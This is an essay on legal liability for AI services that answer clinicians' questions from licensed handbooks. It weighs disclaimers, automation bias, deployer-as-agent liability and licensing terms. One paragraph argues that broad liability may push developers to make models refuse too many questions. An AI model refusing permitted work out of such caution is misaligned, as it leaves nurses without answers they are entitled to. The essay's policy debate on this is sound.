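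A fair warning should tell users what the operator has tested and what users still need to check. A limit on liability moves the cost of errors without making them rarer. Some limit may be reasonable between a publisher and a large hospital that can buy insurance. But an operator that calls its answers reliable and caps its liability at $100 is asking users to trust those answers while accepting almost no financial responsibility for errors.

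### Whether professionals check

Operators reply that professionals have to check anyway. A doctor still has a duty to the patient when using software, and only the treating clinician knows the patient's full situation. This principle is sound, but the contracts extend it into a duty to catch every error, including those the operator could catch for 2 cents.

The best figures on whether people open links come from ordinary web searches. In "Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results" (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The adults clicked on a link in the AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Clinicians choosing a dose surely check more often, but operators don't seem to publish how often, although they could find out from their logs.

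Suppose nurses open the link for 20% of answers and, when they do, notice 80% of the dropped conditions. They would catch 16% of these errors and miss 84%. Even if they opened every link, they would miss 20%.

Telling people to be careful has limited effect. In "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners over-rely on automated advice, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. "Automation bias" (2012), a review by Kate Goddard and colleagues of studies of clinical decision software, estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. These studies concern older systems, but UpToDate's medical chief also accepts that clinicians don't always recognise AI errors, according to DistilINFO (2025).

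Matthias noticed a related problem in 2004. He discussed a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, where requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose. Nurses who consult the handbook service are experts, but they often lack the time to check its answers.

The claim that users understand the limits has the same weakness. In a discussion of false statements about people on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh allows that a new immunity for AI companies might make sense if users treated answers only as "a first stab" and didn't act on them hastily. That condition is reasonable, but an operator that wants to rely on it should have to show that its own users behave this way.

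### Making the deployer answer

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, propose that the law treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. They argue that a company that would be liable for a human writer's inaccurate summary should be liable for the same summary from a machine, because otherwise the company would have an incentive to replace employees with software to avoid liability. Their examples include a traditional publisher that uses AI to summarise its own publications.

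This proposal gives the patient one party to sue and fits most of the table. However, employers don't pay for every mistake their staff make. A doctor who gives wrong advice commits malpractice only if a competent doctor would have done better. The analogy therefore supports a standard of competence. For the handbook service, that standard could be what a competent person would have written from the same handbook. Such a person wouldn't leave out the kidney rule. A clerk might pass on the misprinted 100 mg but a pharmacist wouldn't, so the operator's responsibility for that error depends on whether it advertises the service as more like a clerk or a pharmacist.

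Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. Their estimate assumes every search produces a summary. In Pew's data only 18% of searches did, which would still mean roughly 2,900 wrong summaries a second, though that share may have risen since.

They accept that liability could make some AI services unprofitable, including AI doctors and lawyers, and are "OK with this outcome". Economic theory partly supports them. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell explained that people who must pay for all the accidents they cause will consider both how carefully to do an activity and how much of it to do. A negligence rule mainly affects how careful they are.

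But an operator who pays for all the harm may receive little of the benefit. Suppose a million answers prevent ten injuries and cause two, each costing $100,000. Patients are $800,000 better off. Under strict liability, the operator owes $200,000. If it earns only $150,000 from those answers after its other costs, it will close the service. An extra 5 cents an answer would cover the shortfall, and a hospital that avoids ten injuries should be glad to pay it. The shortfall would be harder to cover for a free service funded by advertising.

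The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* raises a different worry, that developers facing broad liability will restrict what their models can say. It mentions a tracker of nearly 100 American liability cases against AI developers. If a handbook service refuses too many questions, nurses could turn to a general chatbot with worse sources. This is a strong argument against liability for every false sentence, but a weak one against liability for errors that a simple check would have caught.

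Leaving everything to contract would avoid some of these problems. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers this option and asks whether people can do better. But a contract between the operator and the hospital can't fairly settle the rights of a patient who took no part in it.

### Good sources and willing licensors

Strict responsibility could also punish operators for using good sources. When a service answers from a handbook, a lawyer can check the answer against the text, but a chatbot that answers from memory leaves no source to check. Courts may expect more from a service that nurses pay for, too. A careful operator could therefore lose more lawsuits than a careless one, even though its answers are better.

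The remedy is to judge a service by how its operator encourages people to use it. If two companies encourage nurses to look up doses on their systems, both should meet the same standard, even if only one licenses a handbook. An operator that kept no records should not benefit from the missing evidence, so a court could presume that its system caused the error. An operator with good sources would then have lower costs, because its system's errors would injure fewer patients.

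Institutions might still refuse to license their texts if one wrong answer could bankrupt them. The licence could protect them without granting complete immunity. It could cap what the society owes the operator for misprints, perhaps at a few years' fees, and leave the patient's claim against the operator untouched. The operator would insure against the rest and include the premium in its price. In return, the society could promise to report every correction within a day. The operator could promise to show the society's editors the answers that used the corrected entry.
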